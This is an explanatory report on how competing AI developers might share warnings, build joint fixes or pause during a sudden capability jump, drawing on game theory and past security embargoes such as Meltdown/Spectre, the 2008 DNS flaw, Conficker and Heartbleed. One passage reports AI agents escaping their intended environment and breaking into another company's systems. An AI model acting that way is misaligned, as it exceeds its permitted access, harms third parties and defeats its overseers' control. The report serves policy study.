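# How Rival AI Developers Could Coordinate on Safety During a Sudden Capability Jump

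## What is a sudden capability jump, and why would rival developers need to act together?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models. These frontier developers compete for customers, staff and computing power, and they keep much of what they learn about their newest models to themselves. Coordinating on safety means sharing some of that knowledge, or making some decisions together, to avoid harm that one company would struggle to prevent alone.

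Rival developers most need to act together after a sudden capability jump, which is a rise in what an AI model can do that is large and fast enough to outrun existing safeguards. Those safeguards include a developer's own tests and filters, as well as outside defenses such as software companies' ability to repair security flaws quickly. Anthropic announced one example, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organizations. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, put the model's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

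A capability jump only has to arrive faster than defenses can adapt. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses a more extreme possibility than seven months, a single system that amounts to many years of ordinary progress at once. The paper treats this as a hypothesis.

### Warning, joint fix and coordinated pause

The developer that sees a jump first can do three different things with its competitors.

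A developer can warn another developer about a danger, flaw or threat that may affect it too. The sender needs to share only what happened, how to recognize it, and perhaps a test that the other firm can run on its own models. The warning has to be sent within hours or days, because it is useful only if it arrives before the same thing happens to the receiver. The receiver promises nothing and decides for itself what to do. The sender has to admit to a problem and sometimes gives away part of its lead. Felstead (2025) calls this incident sharing in a legal paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, and expects it to stop labs from repeating one another's mistakes.

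In a joint fix, several firms work together to solve a problem they share. They now exchange far more detailed information, including the inputs that defeat a safeguard, test results, training methods and possibly access to the models themselves. Felstead describes forms of collaboration that include joint safety testing, pooled computing power and the exchange of alignment methods, which are techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend. Such work takes at least days and often weeks. The firm that starts it spends staff time on a problem its rivals also have and shows them methods it paid to develop.

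A coordinated pause is an agreement among developers to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of models. It can involve little technical content, but that content has to be reliable because each firm needs to know that the others have really stopped. Timing matters more than in a joint fix, because a firm that stops three weeks before its rivals gives them a three-week advantage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Firms could hardly settle these terms during an emergency, so they have to do most of the work beforehand. The first firm to pause risks losing revenue and its place in the market. A pause also carries the greatest legal risk, because an agreement among competitors to hold back products looks, on its face, like a cartel.

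### Why one developer may not be enough

A developer that finds a problem in its own model can often deal with it alone. OpenAI did so, at least in part, in the summer of 2026, when it paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

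The same flaw can exist in several companies' models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, reports that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thinks every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a broader admission from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Both men have a stake in the matter, but each was conceding a weakness in his own company's work as well as in that of its rivals, which makes the claim of a shared problem easier to believe.

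Rivals may also reach the same capability within months. Epoch AI placed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. That put it behind the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners but very close to an earlier internal version. When two companies' models are about as far apart as two versions of one model, holding a model back gains a little time. The usefulness of that time depends on whether anyone else knows what is coming.

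A developer that pauses alone mostly changes who leads. Anthropic argues in its essay that one lab could stop immediately, but whoever continues could take the lead, and a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. As a company near the front, Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing this, but the argument holds whenever the developers that continue are close behind and no more careful than the one that stopped.

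### Safety as a collective action problem

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote, gave the standard description of this situation. If one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut too. They end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes it would do better by defecting. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing in everything else.

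The payoffs to one firm, facing one rival, look like this:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm cooperates | a | b |
| Firm defects | c | d |

If p is the probability that the rival cooperates, the firm does better by cooperating when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Changing any of these five values can make cooperation more likely. Firms can trust each other more (higher p), gain more from mutual restraint (higher a), or lose less when they hold back and a rival does not (higher b). They can also gain less from exploiting a rival's restraint (lower c) or expect a worse outcome from a race in which nobody holds back (lower d).

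Trust is not enough in a strict prisoner's dilemma, where c is larger than a and d is larger than b. The inequality then fails whatever the value of p, so a firm would press on even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Either the payoffs have to change or the game has to repeat, so that a firm that defects can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues think repeated problems of this kind are generally easier to solve than one-off ones. They also point out that very fast AI progress would make the situation more like a one-off game, and that cooperation is harder when the front-runners are close. Both conditions are present in a capability jump among closely matched companies.

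The paper acknowledges its model's limits. The model assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, although late entrants do better in many markets, and it treats cooperation as all or nothing. The pharmaceutical industry also rewards speed but has no comparable race to the bottom on safety. According to the paper, the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive. A sudden leap would weaken those pressures because they mostly work after the fact.

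Some recent evidence fits this account. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Players responded to their opponent's earlier moves, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Companies with boards and lawyers may behave differently, but if the result carries over at all, a capability jump could lead to more unsafe development because it leaves every developer except one behind.

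Employees of the companies describe their position similarly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July 2026 acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single lab from slowing down alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, cites "a collective action problem" and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy once committed the company to bring its models' risk down to acceptable levels whatever others did. Now, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.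 The policy says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the firm commitment lapses as rivals catch up, which is when, according to the theory, the race is at its worst.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, gives another reason for the change. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Any scheme that puts the burden of responding to a danger on the developer that discovers it has this weakness.

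The theory assumes that each firm would prefer a world in which everyone holds back. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that each lab might instead believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. That belief can be sincere, and better payoffs and more trust would not obviously change it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company can push others toward responsible practices more forcefully when it is in the lead, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that even those trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so good faith would not settle the matter.

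In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead thinks that none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei instead says the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them during a pause. Labs that each believed they were more careful than their rivals would also have refused. This is the one large test of a general appeal, and it does not show which explanation is right.

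The objection is strong against a lone pause, which lets less careful rivals get ahead. It is weaker against a joint pause that everyone can verify, since a careful leader would keep its lead. It has almost no force against warnings about plain flaws, because a company that thinks its rivals are careless has more reason to tell them that something is dangerous.

### What a promise to warn is worth

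A simple calculation shows why two firms might agree in advance to warn each other of dangers, even though neither would choose to give a warning once it had found one. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose one firm discovers a danger that affects both. If it warns the other, it loses 3 because its lead shrinks, and the other firm gains 5.

If this happens only once, the finder loses 3 by speaking and nothing by keeping quiet. A firm that counts only its own interest will keep quiet, although the two firms together would have been 2 better off. Now suppose that they make a standing promise to warn each other, and that each is equally likely to be the finder or the receiver. Each can then expect

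0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = +1

per incident. The promise still has to survive the day on which it costs something. On that day the finder pays 3, and each later incident is worth 1 to it on average. If one breach would end the arrangement, keeping the promise pays only for a firm that expects more than three further incidents. A jump that looks likely to decide the race removes that future, and the incentive with it.

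The result also fails when discovery rates are unequal enough. If one firm makes 80% of the discoveries, the promise is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4 to that firm and +3.4 to the other. A firm that makes more than 62.5% of the discoveries does better to stay out. The two firms together still gain 2 per incident, so the weaker firm could in principle compensate the stronger one for taking part, perhaps with computing power or its own research.

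Distrust does similar damage. If each firm expects the other to keep its word only half the time, a firm that keeps its own word has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.25. With these numbers, the other firm has to be at least 60% reliable before the promise is worth making.

Then there is the rival that uses the warning to catch up. If that raises the finder's cost from 3 to 6, the promise is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 6 = −0.5 to each. (Part of the finder's extra loss is the receiver's gain, and between evenly matched firms such gains would cancel out over time. They do not cancel when a lead is worth more to the firm that holds it than catching up is worth to its rival, as can happen when two equal competitors drive down each other's profits.)

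### How a capability warning differs from a bug report

How likely a rival is to catch up depends on what the warning is about. A firm that receives a software bug report can reproduce the defect and patch it, which leaves the two firms in much the same competitive position as before. Some warnings between AI developers are similar, such as those about a phrasing that gets past the safety training of several models or a hole in the closed environment where agents run.

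When a developer warns its rivals that a model has gained a dangerous capability, their safety teams can prepare, but the researchers building their next models also learn that the capability is achievable. A rival that was unsure whether to invest in pursuing it now knows the money would not be wasted. Any details about how the capability appeared, such as the training method or the size of the model, can help those researchers reproduce it. A developer that believes it is the most careful therefore has a reason to withhold the warning, even if it would readily report an ordinary flaw.

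There may also be no patch for a new capability, because a model that writes working attacks is not malfunctioning. Epoch AI suggests that the same skill helps defenders, who can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real. The remaining options are to restrict access, monitor how people use the model and repair the systems it could attack, and much of the repair falls to organizations that have never trained a model. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks of use by partner organizations, enough to move the bottleneck in cyber defense from finding flaws to patching them. Firms can agree to keep an ordinary bug secret until its patch is ready, an arrangement called an embargo, but an embargo on a capability would have no such end date.

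Finally, the receiver cannot easily check what it is told, whereas anyone with the right software can test a bug report in an afternoon. Some observers saw little advantage in Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5, partly because they were looking at results from the early version and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several of the tests. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported "a step up over previous frontier models", but the institute, a British government body, had access to the model. Epoch AI's comparison, which used newer and harder tests, appeared two months after the announcement. Until then, a rival without access would have had to rely on the word of a competitor that also had a product to promote.

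## How did competing firms handle Meltdown and Spectre?

Rival firms have had to share urgent secrets before. In June 2017, a Google researcher told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in most modern processors, which became known as Meltdown and Spectre. Congress later asked the firms to explain how they shared the information. In The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018), Will Dormann, then an analyst at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), calls the case the largest of its kind that his group had ever been part of. CERT/CC acts as a coordinator, a neutral party that passes information about a flaw between its finder and the affected firms.

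Both flaws come from a technique that speeds up processors. Rather than sit idle, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small area of fast memory. An attacker who can run code on the machine can measure those traces and work out the contents of protected memory, including passwords and encryption keys. From inside a virtual machine, the kind that cloud companies rent out, Horn (2018) read the host computer's protected memory at around 1,500 bytes a second. In written testimony to a Senate committee, Manion (2018) said that only newly designed chips would fully remove most of the flaws. Until then, protection meant changing the chips' internal code, operating systems, browsers and the software that divides a cloud server among customers, all of which different companies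 write. Matt Linton of Google's incident response team said in *CPU Vulnerability Security with Matt Linton and Paul Turner*, an episode of the Google Cloud Platform Podcast, that if Google had repaired only its own systems, Apple's and Microsoft's would have stayed vulnerable and Google's users would still have been at risk.

### From the first email to the early disclosure

Jann Horn worked for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in any company's products and normally gives the company 90 days to fix them before it publishes. On June 1, 2017, Horn emailed the three chip companies a warning they could test for themselves, with a description of Spectre and a demonstration of the attack. The report of Meltdown followed by late July, because Horn had at first thought such an attack unlikely to work. According to The Verge, Horn asked each company to work out how it was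 affected and notify others that might be affected, but not to share information unnecessarily.

Arm's chief marketing officer later testified at a hearing that the company had told some of its customers about the flaws within ten days (Nextgov, *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures*, 2018). Intel (2018) wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that a core group of companies first developed protections, and that Intel then gave computer makers and cloud providers the information they needed to test and install them.

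Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have expired on August 30. Google did not protect its own data centers against Meltdown and the first variant of Spectre until September and October, according to Barth (2018), in *How tech companies worked together to fix Spectre and Meltdown flaws*. After consulting the other companies, Project Zero extended the deadline to January 9, 2018.

For the first five months, most of these firms worked on the problem separately, with the chip companies as intermediaries. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, said on a panel with Google and Microsoft at the Black Hat security conference in August 2018 that the chip companies seldom talk to each other (TechTarget, *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process*, 2018). In early November, the chip companies, the researchers and a few large software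 firms met face to face. Lawyers first had to work out an agreement that kept proprietary information out of the discussion, SC Magazine (2018) reported from the same panel. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response center, said that collaboration then increased by an order of magnitude.

By November outsiders could see signs of the problem. Linux runs most cloud servers and its developers work in public, so the protections appeared on an open mailing list before anyone could explain their purpose. *Notes from the Intelpocalypse* (Corbet, 2018) reports that rumors were already circulating when the Linux news site LWN first covered the work that month. On December 18 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, accepted a related change that would normally have waited for the next release. On December 26 an AMD engineer explained on the public list why AMD's chips did not need the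 new patch, which slowed processors down. The explanation mentioned speculative memory access, so anyone following the list could tell where to look for the flaw.

On January 2, The Register, a British technology site, published what it had worked out about the flaws. The next morning a researcher known as brainsmoke, who was not part of the embargo, posted a screenshot of a working attack. Google lifted the embargo that afternoon, January 3, after 216 of the planned 222 days.

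### Who heard late, and who did not hear at all

Google's response team heard about the flaws only in mid-July, 45 days after Horn's email. Project Zero treats Google like any other company, so it left the chip companies to tell Google. They assumed Horn already had, even though he had written in the email that he had not notified other parts of Google. The mistake apparently happened because nobody had the job of checking who knew.

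The joint effort did not cover web browsers until late October, when Microsoft told the other firms it had built an attack that worked through a browser, which a malicious website could use against its visitors. Google and Microsoft both make browsers and had known of the flaws for months, so telling a company about the flaws did not bring in every team that needed to act.

Linux developers fared worse. *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown, Spectre Response* (Kerner, 2018) reports on a talk by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He said some kernel developers heard rumors on October 25, and only because another large operating system company had pressed Intel to tell them. Red Hat received official word at the end of November, after the face-to-face meeting.

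CERT/CC and US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, both exist to deal with such emergencies, but they learned of the flaws from the public announcement on January 3. Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, named Lenovo and Alibaba among the companies that had known earlier. The Senate Commerce Committee later confirmed that Huawei had known too, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* (2018).

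The order of notification worried Congress because Chinese authorities could have learned about the flaws before American ones. A former National Security Agency employee told the Journal it was a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew of Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners, because it routinely monitors such communications. Alibaba said the idea that it had shared the information was baseless. At Black Hat, a Lenovo employee in the audience said that only about a dozen colleagues had known, all in the United States. The researchers the Journal interviewed had no evidence of misuse.

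### What the companies told Congress

In January 2018 the House committee wrote to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It asked who had proposed the embargo, when they had informed US-CERT and CERT/CC, and whether they had considered the effects on hospitals, power companies and other critical services. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018) reports that, according to the replies, Project Zero had set the embargo after consulting the other companies, none of the seven had told US-CERT or CERT/CC beforehand, and all considered the process standard industry practice.

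The companies' reasons for not telling the government are hard to reconcile. Intel wrote that it had planned to brief governments before January 9 but that the leak came first. It also thought the risk to most industrial control systems was low, because they rarely run untrusted software. Linton said at Black Hat that the government could have done nothing with the information. If that was right, Intel seems to have had little reason to plan a briefing. Arm's witness at the Senate hearing in July gave another reason, that the flaws were unprecedentedly complex, and expected the government to get earlier notice in future.

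Manion notes that companies with customers in many countries face a difficult decision about which governments to tell. Microsoft already had a program that gives qualified governments five days' advance notice of flaws. But Meltdown and Spectre became public six days earlier than planned, so that notice would have arrived a day after the news.

Intel declined to testify at the hearing. John Thune, the committee's chairman, called the delays and omissions "a big mistake" but preferred a solution without legislation.

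### How the secrecy worked

Project Zero controlled the date of disclosure, while the chip companies decided who was told beforehand. Linton said the chip companies "owned the embargo" and that he had pushed for them to include others. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* reports that Google took the same position in its reply to Congress, saying that the affected companies decide whom to tell. AMD replied that it had told nobody. That left Intel and Arm to draw up most of the list, and both had customers they wanted to look after.

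Intel gave its customers information only after they agreed to keep it confidential until January 9. Such an agreement is between Intel and one customer, and does not by itself allow two customers who both know the secret to discuss it with each other. Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical all sell versions of Linux and normally repair security flaws together. According to Kroah-Hartman, Intel kept the three apart and never told Oracle, which has its own version. The companies developed different solutions to the same problem. Intel let the developers talk to one another only in the last week of December, after they complained loudly.

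At Black Hat, Linton suggested the modest remedy of telling each party who else already knows. This would probably have caught the mistake over Google's response team, and it would have shown the Linux companies which others they could ask permission to contact.

The agreements could not bind anyone who found the flaws independently. When researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria reported Meltdown to Intel in December, Intel told them that it already knew about the flaw, that the matter was secret, and that they could publish on a set day. They complied, although Intel had given them no information that it could have withheld until they promised secrecy.

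### Retpoline

One fix, Retpoline, passed directly between competitors. It protects against the second variant of Spectre, in which an attacker manipulates the processor's prediction of where a program will jump next. For several months, Google thought it could protect itself only by turning off the chip features responsible, which would have slowed its applications considerably. Then Paul Turner, a Google engineer, devised Retpoline, which changes a program as it is compiled from source code into machine instructions so that an attacker can no longer influence the prediction. Programmers did not have to rewrite their code, and Google reported almost no loss of speed.

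Turner explained Retpoline to Microsoft and other companies, even though Google competes with Microsoft and Amazon in cloud computing. Doerr asked the Black Hat audience, "Who shares mitigations with competitors?" Google could have kept Retpoline to itself and offered faster machines than rivals that had to disable the features.

Google had good commercial reasons to share, though. Many of its cloud customers run operating systems that other companies write, and Linton pointed out on the podcast that he was speaking from an Apple laptop. By sharing, Google gave up a temporary advantage in speed and got better protection for systems it used but could not repair. Even so, the engineers shared little until the lawyers agreed on terms. Before the November meeting, Linton said, "we were all afraid to talk to one another."

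### What the secrecy cost those left out

When the news broke, Google, Microsoft and Amazon could tell their cloud customers almost at once that they were largely protected. Digital Journal reported that the largest providers had at least 60 days to prepare. Smaller competitors were only starting to work on fixes. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the cloud company Joyent, complained to The Wall Street Journal that others had a six-month head start. DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on January 19.

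Several of the excluded companies then organized a joint response of their own, as the insiders had done over five months. An executive at the French provider Scaleway contacted two competitors, OVH and Packet, and with DigitalOcean, Linode and Vultr they set up a shared channel on the messaging service Slack to pass on news of fixes. DatacenterDynamics reported that Amazon's cloud business and members of the Red Hat and Ubuntu teams later joined. Starting the group was presumably much easier because the flaws were already public and there was no secret to protect.

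CERT/CC had to write its first public advice without preparation. It recommended replacing the processor, which was technically correct but impractical for an organization with thousands of computers. A few days later it changed the advice to installing patches, and Dormann said the first version would have been more accurate with earlier notice. Antivirus makers were also unprepared, and their products blocked some of the patches.

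Some of the patches were faulty. Manion's list includes Intel updates that made computers unstable, Windows updates that stopped some AMD machines from starting, and an early Meltdown patch for Windows 7 that let any user take complete control of the computer. The choice of insiders doesn't explain all of these faults, because Intel and Microsoft had both had months to prepare. Manion attributes them to the complexity of the technology and, in some cases, a lack of lead time.

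### How long such a secret can last

Horn's announcement lists ten other people who had reported the flaws before the disclosure. The Graz team finished its attack on December 3, about six months after the first email. Another researcher, Anders Fogh, had tried something similar in July and published the negative result. The flaws had been in processors for about 20 years before several people found them within months of each other, probably because earlier public research had led them all in the same direction.

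The work of fixing Meltdown and Spectre exposed the flaws early, which discreet insiders cannot prevent. Doerr said that thousands of people across the industry worked on the problem and that he was shocked it had stayed secret for so long. The published accounts trace the early break to the public Linux patches and the AMD engineer's message, and none describes an insider leaking the secret to a reporter. Competition also contributed to the early disclosure, since AMD did not want a patch that would slow its chips for no reason.

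A hint also makes a flaw much faster to find. Brainsmoke used the rumors as a guide and had a working attack the morning after The Register's article. Schneier adds in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* that a flaw is much harder to keep secret when many companies have to adapt and distribute the patch. The most widely shared flaws therefore need the longest embargoes but are the least likely to stay secret that long. Manion concluded that embargoes should be shorter when more participants are involved, and thought a flaw of this size was unlikely to stay secret through a long one.

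### Was it a success?

Many specialists thought the firms had handled the flaws well. Katie Moussouris, who helped write both Microsoft's procedures and the international standards for such cases, told The Verge that this was probably the best anyone could have done. Manion called the process "reasonably successful" because competitors had cooperated and large providers had protected many users at once. If Project Zero had kept to its 90-day deadline, it would have published before Google had protected its own data centers and before browser makers had joined the effort. Intel knew of no attacks during the embargo, but this is limited evidence that none occurred, because MeriTalk reports testimony at the Senate hearing that there was no way to track whether anyone had used the flaws.

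The critics were mostly people whom the chip companies had left out. Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD operating system project, called this "selective disclosure". Kroah-Hartman said that Intel had "really messed up", and pointed out that the excluded Debian project makes one of the most widely used versions of Linux. Manion, despite his praise, thought the companies had put too much emphasis on preventing a leak.

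The case for a long embargo is fairly strong, but the choice of insiders is harder to defend. Linton and Robinson both said that the people to include are those who can help. This rule may justify telling Lenovo and Alibaba, which had to protect their own customers, while leaving out a government agency. But it would also have included Debian, Oracle and the smaller cloud companies, which had systems to patch too. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of no early disclosure that US-CERT had caused, and of only a few by organizations that CERT/CC had notified. Manion was speaking for an organization that wanted to be included, but that record suggests telling it would have added little risk.

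Intel seems to have accepted part of the criticism. When Foreshadow, a flaw in the same family, became public in August 2018, Linux developers had received proper notice and prepared fixes together. Kroah-Hartman said that Windows and Linux developers now had a "wonderful back channel" and were fixing bugs for each other.

### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers could easily repeat these organizational failures. A frontier developer that warns a competitor needs to know which team will receive the message and needs confirmation that the right people have it. The firms also need to agree, before an emergency starts, on the terms under which their engineers may talk. In 2017, the firms handling Meltdown and Spectre took five months to agree on such terms and still had two months to work under them. The whole embargo lasted about as long as Epoch AI's estimate of Mythos Preview's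 lead over the trend, so an equally slow response to a similar jump would finish about when other developers could be expected to have the capability anyway.

Rediscovery is at least as likely among AI developers, which use similar methods and watch each other closely. Their reactions may also reveal that something is wrong. If three companies restricted the same feature in the same week, outsiders would start looking for the reason, as they did with the Linux patches. If the organizations that have to repair the systems a new model could attack were the last to hear, they would be in Joyent's position.

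AI developers have less incentive to coordinate than these firms did, however. Intel's customers needed its help, Intel needed them to distribute its updates, and Google and Microsoft depended on each other's products. AI developers sell competing models and mostly do not need a rival's model to be safe in order to run their own. In 2017, the chip companies were the most direct competitors, and they shared the least. The firms also had an attack they could test and patches to work toward, while a warning about a new AI capability may come with neither.

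The companies also did not agree to hold back a product. Six months after the disclosure, Senator Cory Gardner complained that the flaw was so widespread that the government was still buying unsecured devices. Meltdown and Spectre are good evidence that rivals can warn each other and build a joint fix. But a coordinated pause would have required Intel, AMD and Arm to stop supplying vulnerable designs, and the published accounts give no sign that anyone proposed this.

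## What do other shared security emergencies show?

Meltdown and Spectre affected an unusually large number of companies, but rivals have dealt with shared emergencies before and since. In 2008, software makers secretly repaired the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. In 2009, security firms worked with domain registries, which keep the official records of internet names, to cut a worm called Conficker off from its author. The 2014 emergency, Heartbleed, was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. In October 2026, news of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, leaked two days before the fix was due.

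| Case | Who took part | Length of secrecy | How it ended | Lesson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNS, 2008 | More than 80 vendors | 99 days, from a meeting on March 31 to the patches on July 8 | Vendors patched together; the details came out 13 days later | A well-chosen fix can hide the flaw |
| Conficker, 2009 | More than a dozen organizations at the launch, then registries for over 100 top-level domains | None for the worm; the group's discussions were private | The author never took control, but many computers stayed infected | Firms that can block an attack may be unable to clean up after it |
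| Heartbleed, 2014 | Google, OpenSSL and a few firms with advance notice | At least 17 days from Google's discovery, 6 from its report to OpenSSL | OpenSSL published two days early, after a second report | Separate finders need a way to learn of each other |
| PHP, 2026 | Close to 100 vendors | 70 days, from August 11 to October 20 | A leak brought the release forward by a day, and one vendor moved sooner still | Participants should settle in advance what ends an embargo |

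### The DNS flaw

When someone looks up a website, a server belonging to their internet provider or employer fetches the address and stores it for later requests. The server recognizes a genuine reply partly by checking that it carries the same number as the request, one of 65,536 possible values. An attacker whose forged reply arrives first with the right number can send everyone who uses that server to a counterfeit site. Specialists had known this for years but thought the attack was slow, because after a failed attempt the attacker had to wait for the stored address to expire. Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found that an attacker could avoid the wait by requesting one made-up name after another in the same domain.

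Kaminsky took the problem to Paul Vixie, who had long been responsible for BIND, the most widely used DNS software. In MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*, Vixie recalls that the explanation took 20 seconds, and that he then told Kaminsky never to repeat it over an insecure cell phone. They invited government experts and engineers from companies such as Microsoft and Cisco to a private meeting. It took place on Microsoft's campus on March 31, according to the security company Sophos, and was meant partly to get the companies to agree that they had a problem. The companies released their patches together on July 8. Claburn (2008), in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*, puts the number of vendors at more than 80.

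The patch made each server send its questions from a randomly chosen port, a numbered channel for network traffic. An attacker now had to guess both the port and the original number, which raised the number of possible combinations from 65,536 to about 4 billion. Some DNS software already used random ports as a general precaution, so engineers who studied the patch could not easily work out Kaminsky's shortcut from it.

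Kaminsky also asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw at the Black Hat conference on August 6. They held off for 13 days, until one researcher published a good guess and a security firm that knew the details briefly posted a confirmation. By then customers had had almost two weeks to install the patch. The Los Angeles Times' *Internet security flaw described as worst in 10 years* (2008) reports that Kaminsky said at the conference that most of the Fortune 500 had installed it. Asking the whole profession not to speculate was much less effective than relying on a small group with work to finish, which had kept the secret for 99 days.

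AI developers could use fixes that don't reveal the flaw. A developer worried that a capability warning would help its rivals catch up could recommend a general precaution, such as tighter limits on what agents can access, without describing the capability that made it urgent. But rivals would have to take the developer's word that it was urgent. Kaminsky's warning was easier to trust because Vixie vouched for him and the engineers at the meeting could check the attack themselves.

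### The Conficker worm

The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and it infected millions of computers. Each infected machine calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's creator could calculate the same list and needed to register only one name to take command of the machines. But researchers also worked out the calculation, so defenders could register the names first.

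Doing so required cooperation among organizations that seldom worked together. The Conficker Working Group, which went public in February 2009, included Microsoft, competing antivirus companies such as Symantec and F-Secure, several registries, and ICANN, the nonprofit that oversees the internet's naming system. According to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, the worm's author then released a version that used many more names and let infected machines pass instructions directly to one another. The new list ran to 50,000 names a day across more than 100 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .de), many of them run by national registries that had never dealt with the group. The group had until April 1 to prepare, when the new version would start using its list.

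iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports the group's own verdict. It considered keeping the author from taking control to be its biggest success, and its inability to clean the infected computers to be its biggest failure. Its members ran the naming system and wrote the antivirus software, but the infected computers belonged to other people, many of whom had never installed the original patch.

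Of the four cases, Conficker comes closest to an agreement to hold something back, because the registries refused to sell particular domain names. They gave up very little, since the names were mostly random strings of letters that no legitimate customer wanted, and the only person they refused was a criminal. This makes it a weak precedent for a coordinated pause, in which firms would hold back the products they most want to sell.

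ICANN set a better precedent afterwards. Registries work under contracts with ICANN, and some emergency measures would have broken the terms. ICANN therefore created the Expedited Registry Security Request, a procedure that lets a registry facing a security threat ask for a temporary waiver. By then ICANN had spent nearly a year on containment (ICANN, 2010), so the procedure came too late for Conficker, but the next group would not have to invent one under pressure.

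### Heartbleed

OpenSSL had a feature that let one computer check whether another was still connected by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated how long the message was, and OpenSSL did not verify the stated length. An attacker could send a single letter, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever the server held next to it in memory, which sometimes included passwords or encryption keys.

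Google found the Heartbleed flaw on or before March 21, 2014, and told OpenSSL on April 1, according to bennyboy64's *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, a Slashdot summary of a Sydney Morning Herald timeline. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many other sites, had about a week's notice and protected itself. Amazon and Yahoo had no notice. In Illawarra Mercury's *google selfish over heartbleed security bug disclosure*, Willy Susilo, a professor at the University of Wollongong, called Google "very selfish in this particular instance".

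Google shared its Retpoline fix more freely three years later, perhaps because it had been able to fix Heartbleed on its own servers without anyone's help. The risk of a leak, which grows with every extra recipient, was a reasonable argument for telling few people about Heartbleed, but it does not explain why Cloudflare was told and Amazon was not.

On April 3 the Finnish testing firm Codenomicon independently found the same flaw and reported it to Finland's national cyber security center, which planned to notify vendors once it had spoken to OpenSSL. For several days two groups kept the flaw secret without knowing about each other. When the Finnish report reached OpenSSL on April 7, the developers decided that two discoveries so close together made waiting too risky, and they published that day instead of on April 9.

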